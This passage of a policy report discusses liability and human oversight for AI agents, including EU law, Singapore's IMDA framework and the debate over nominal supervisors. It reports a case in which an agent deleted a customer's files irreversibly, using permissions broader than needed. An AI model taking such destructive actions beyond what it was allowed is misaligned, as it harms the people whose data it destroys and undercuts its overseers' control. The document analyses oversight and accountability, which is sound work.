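| Permissions at the time, and who had changed them | The firm and its hosting company | Who let the agent delete accounts |
| Approvals, including the text displayed and any "don't ask again" rules | The firm or the developer | Whether anyone agreed to the deletion, and what they saw |
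| Versions of the model, agent software and settings | The developer and the firm | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Backup settings and attempts to restore | The hosting company | Whether somebody could still have saved the files |

Running the agent again would not replace the trace, because the model might choose different steps. Like backups, the records also need to be kept out of the agent's reach. If the agent used an employee's login, the deletion log will contain that employee's name, which could bring suspicion on them even if they were asleep at the time.

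Her simplest claim is probably against the firm. The new directive makes the firm liable for the agent only if it developed the agent itself, or substantially modified it outside the developer's control. Otherwise she would rely on French rules about contracts and negligence, which the directive leaves in place. If the firm promised in the contract to keep her files, it may not matter much why the agent deleted them.

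The trace matters more if she claims against the developer. A developer that has the trace and withholds it faces a presumption that its agent was defective. If the developer deleted the trace months ago, the outcome is uncertain, and she would have to persuade the court that a defect was likely. If only the firm had the trace and lost it, the developer has nothing to disclose, but she still has the same difficulty showing a defect. She could point out that the agent deleted a customer with different files and a different address. The developer could reply that the firm had told the agent to match names, but without a record of the instruction, neither side could prove what it said.

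The firm's carelessness with permissions and backups would not reduce the developer's liability to Anne Martin. It would matter when the two companies argued about who should bear the cost, and each would then want the other's records. If she had been running a business from the archive, the directive would not cover her lost data, and she would have to rely on contract and other national law.

The AI Act's logging rules would not have required anyone to keep the trace, because a family archive is not a high-risk use. Even if it had been, the minimum retention period would have ended three months before she noticed.

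### Singapore's alternative to constant supervision

Singapore's government, through its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents the guidance as advice to organisations. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore advises organisations to start by limiting what an agent can access, considering how reversible its actions are. It also recommends that people approve actions at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions, and that organisations monitor the rest and introduce agents gradually. The framework distinguishes structural controls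 from rules written into a prompt. Its advice clearly covers PocketOS's problem with an over-powerful token.

Unlike Article 14, the framework recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective. The revised version suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times help identify reviewers who answered too quickly to have read a prompt. Override rates are as hard to interpret as Claude Code's 97% approval rate, so planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would be a better test.

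IMDA also expects end users to act responsibly once the organisation has told them what an agent can do, which data it can access and what they are responsible for. This expectation is fairer to a user who can change the agent's settings than to an employee who can't. The framework is voluntary, so organisations that already take the problem seriously may be the most likely to follow it.

### Whether the law should require human oversight

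Supporters of a legal duty can point out that testing before release will never cover everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot list all of an agent's possible action sequences, and that most deployers cannot afford thorough testing, so somebody has to judge the agent's actions as it works. Passi and Singh add that better agents will still fail, though less often. A duty to supply a stop control and a log also prevents vendors from leaving them out to please customers who prefer a smoother product.

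Critics reply that the duty will produce supervisors in name only. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when a pause button or approval prompt makes an agent look supervised without the conditions for real supervision. A nominal supervisor can be worse than none if her presence persuades a company to give the agent wider permissions. She is then also the obvious person to blame when the agent makes a mistake.

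The AI Act relies less on human supervisors than this criticism suggests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after other requirements are met, including those on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve every step. But Mitchell and colleagues are right that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can do what the rules require at each decision. The critics' prediction is likely to come true if authorities check only that a supervisor exists. Checking how many errors the supervisor catches would give a deployer with poor results a reason to add technical blocks or stop using the agent for that task.

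*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* favours a proposal by Green to replace individual oversight with institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the decision would then need democratic review and approval. This puts the burden of oversight on people who can still refuse the system altogether, rather than on the person monitoring it. The proposal makes most sense for public bodies. Democratic approval would be excessive for every agent a company uses to sort folders, but the company could still require the same justification internally.

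Passi and Singh want deployers to require access to the records relevant to an incident, and an independent review. Both proposals would fit alongside the existing rules. With such audit rights, Anne Martin's storage firm could have obtained whatever the developer held without first going to court. The EU's AI Office can already order some companies to retain data and explain their systems, but this power mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and an order cannot recover a deleted trace.

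Audit rights have a drawback, because traces can contain customers' private data and companies' trade secrets. Keeping traces for ten years in case somebody sues would put that information at risk. A deployer could keep full traces for a short time and a smaller record of deletions, payments, approvals and software versions for longer. It could also preserve the full trace whenever anyone reports a problem. Courts applying the product liability directive can already protect trade secrets during disclosure, and an independent reviewer could work under similar limits.

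A regulator could calculate whether supervisors have the time that Passi and Singh want for them. If a company sends one employee 200 approval prompts in an eight-hour day, she has at most 144 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks and does no other work. AgentGUI's users needed about 90 seconds to answer a single question about a trace. Her employer could send her fewer prompts or assign more people to share them. She would also need the authority to stop the agent when she is unsure, without having to justify the lost output to her manager.
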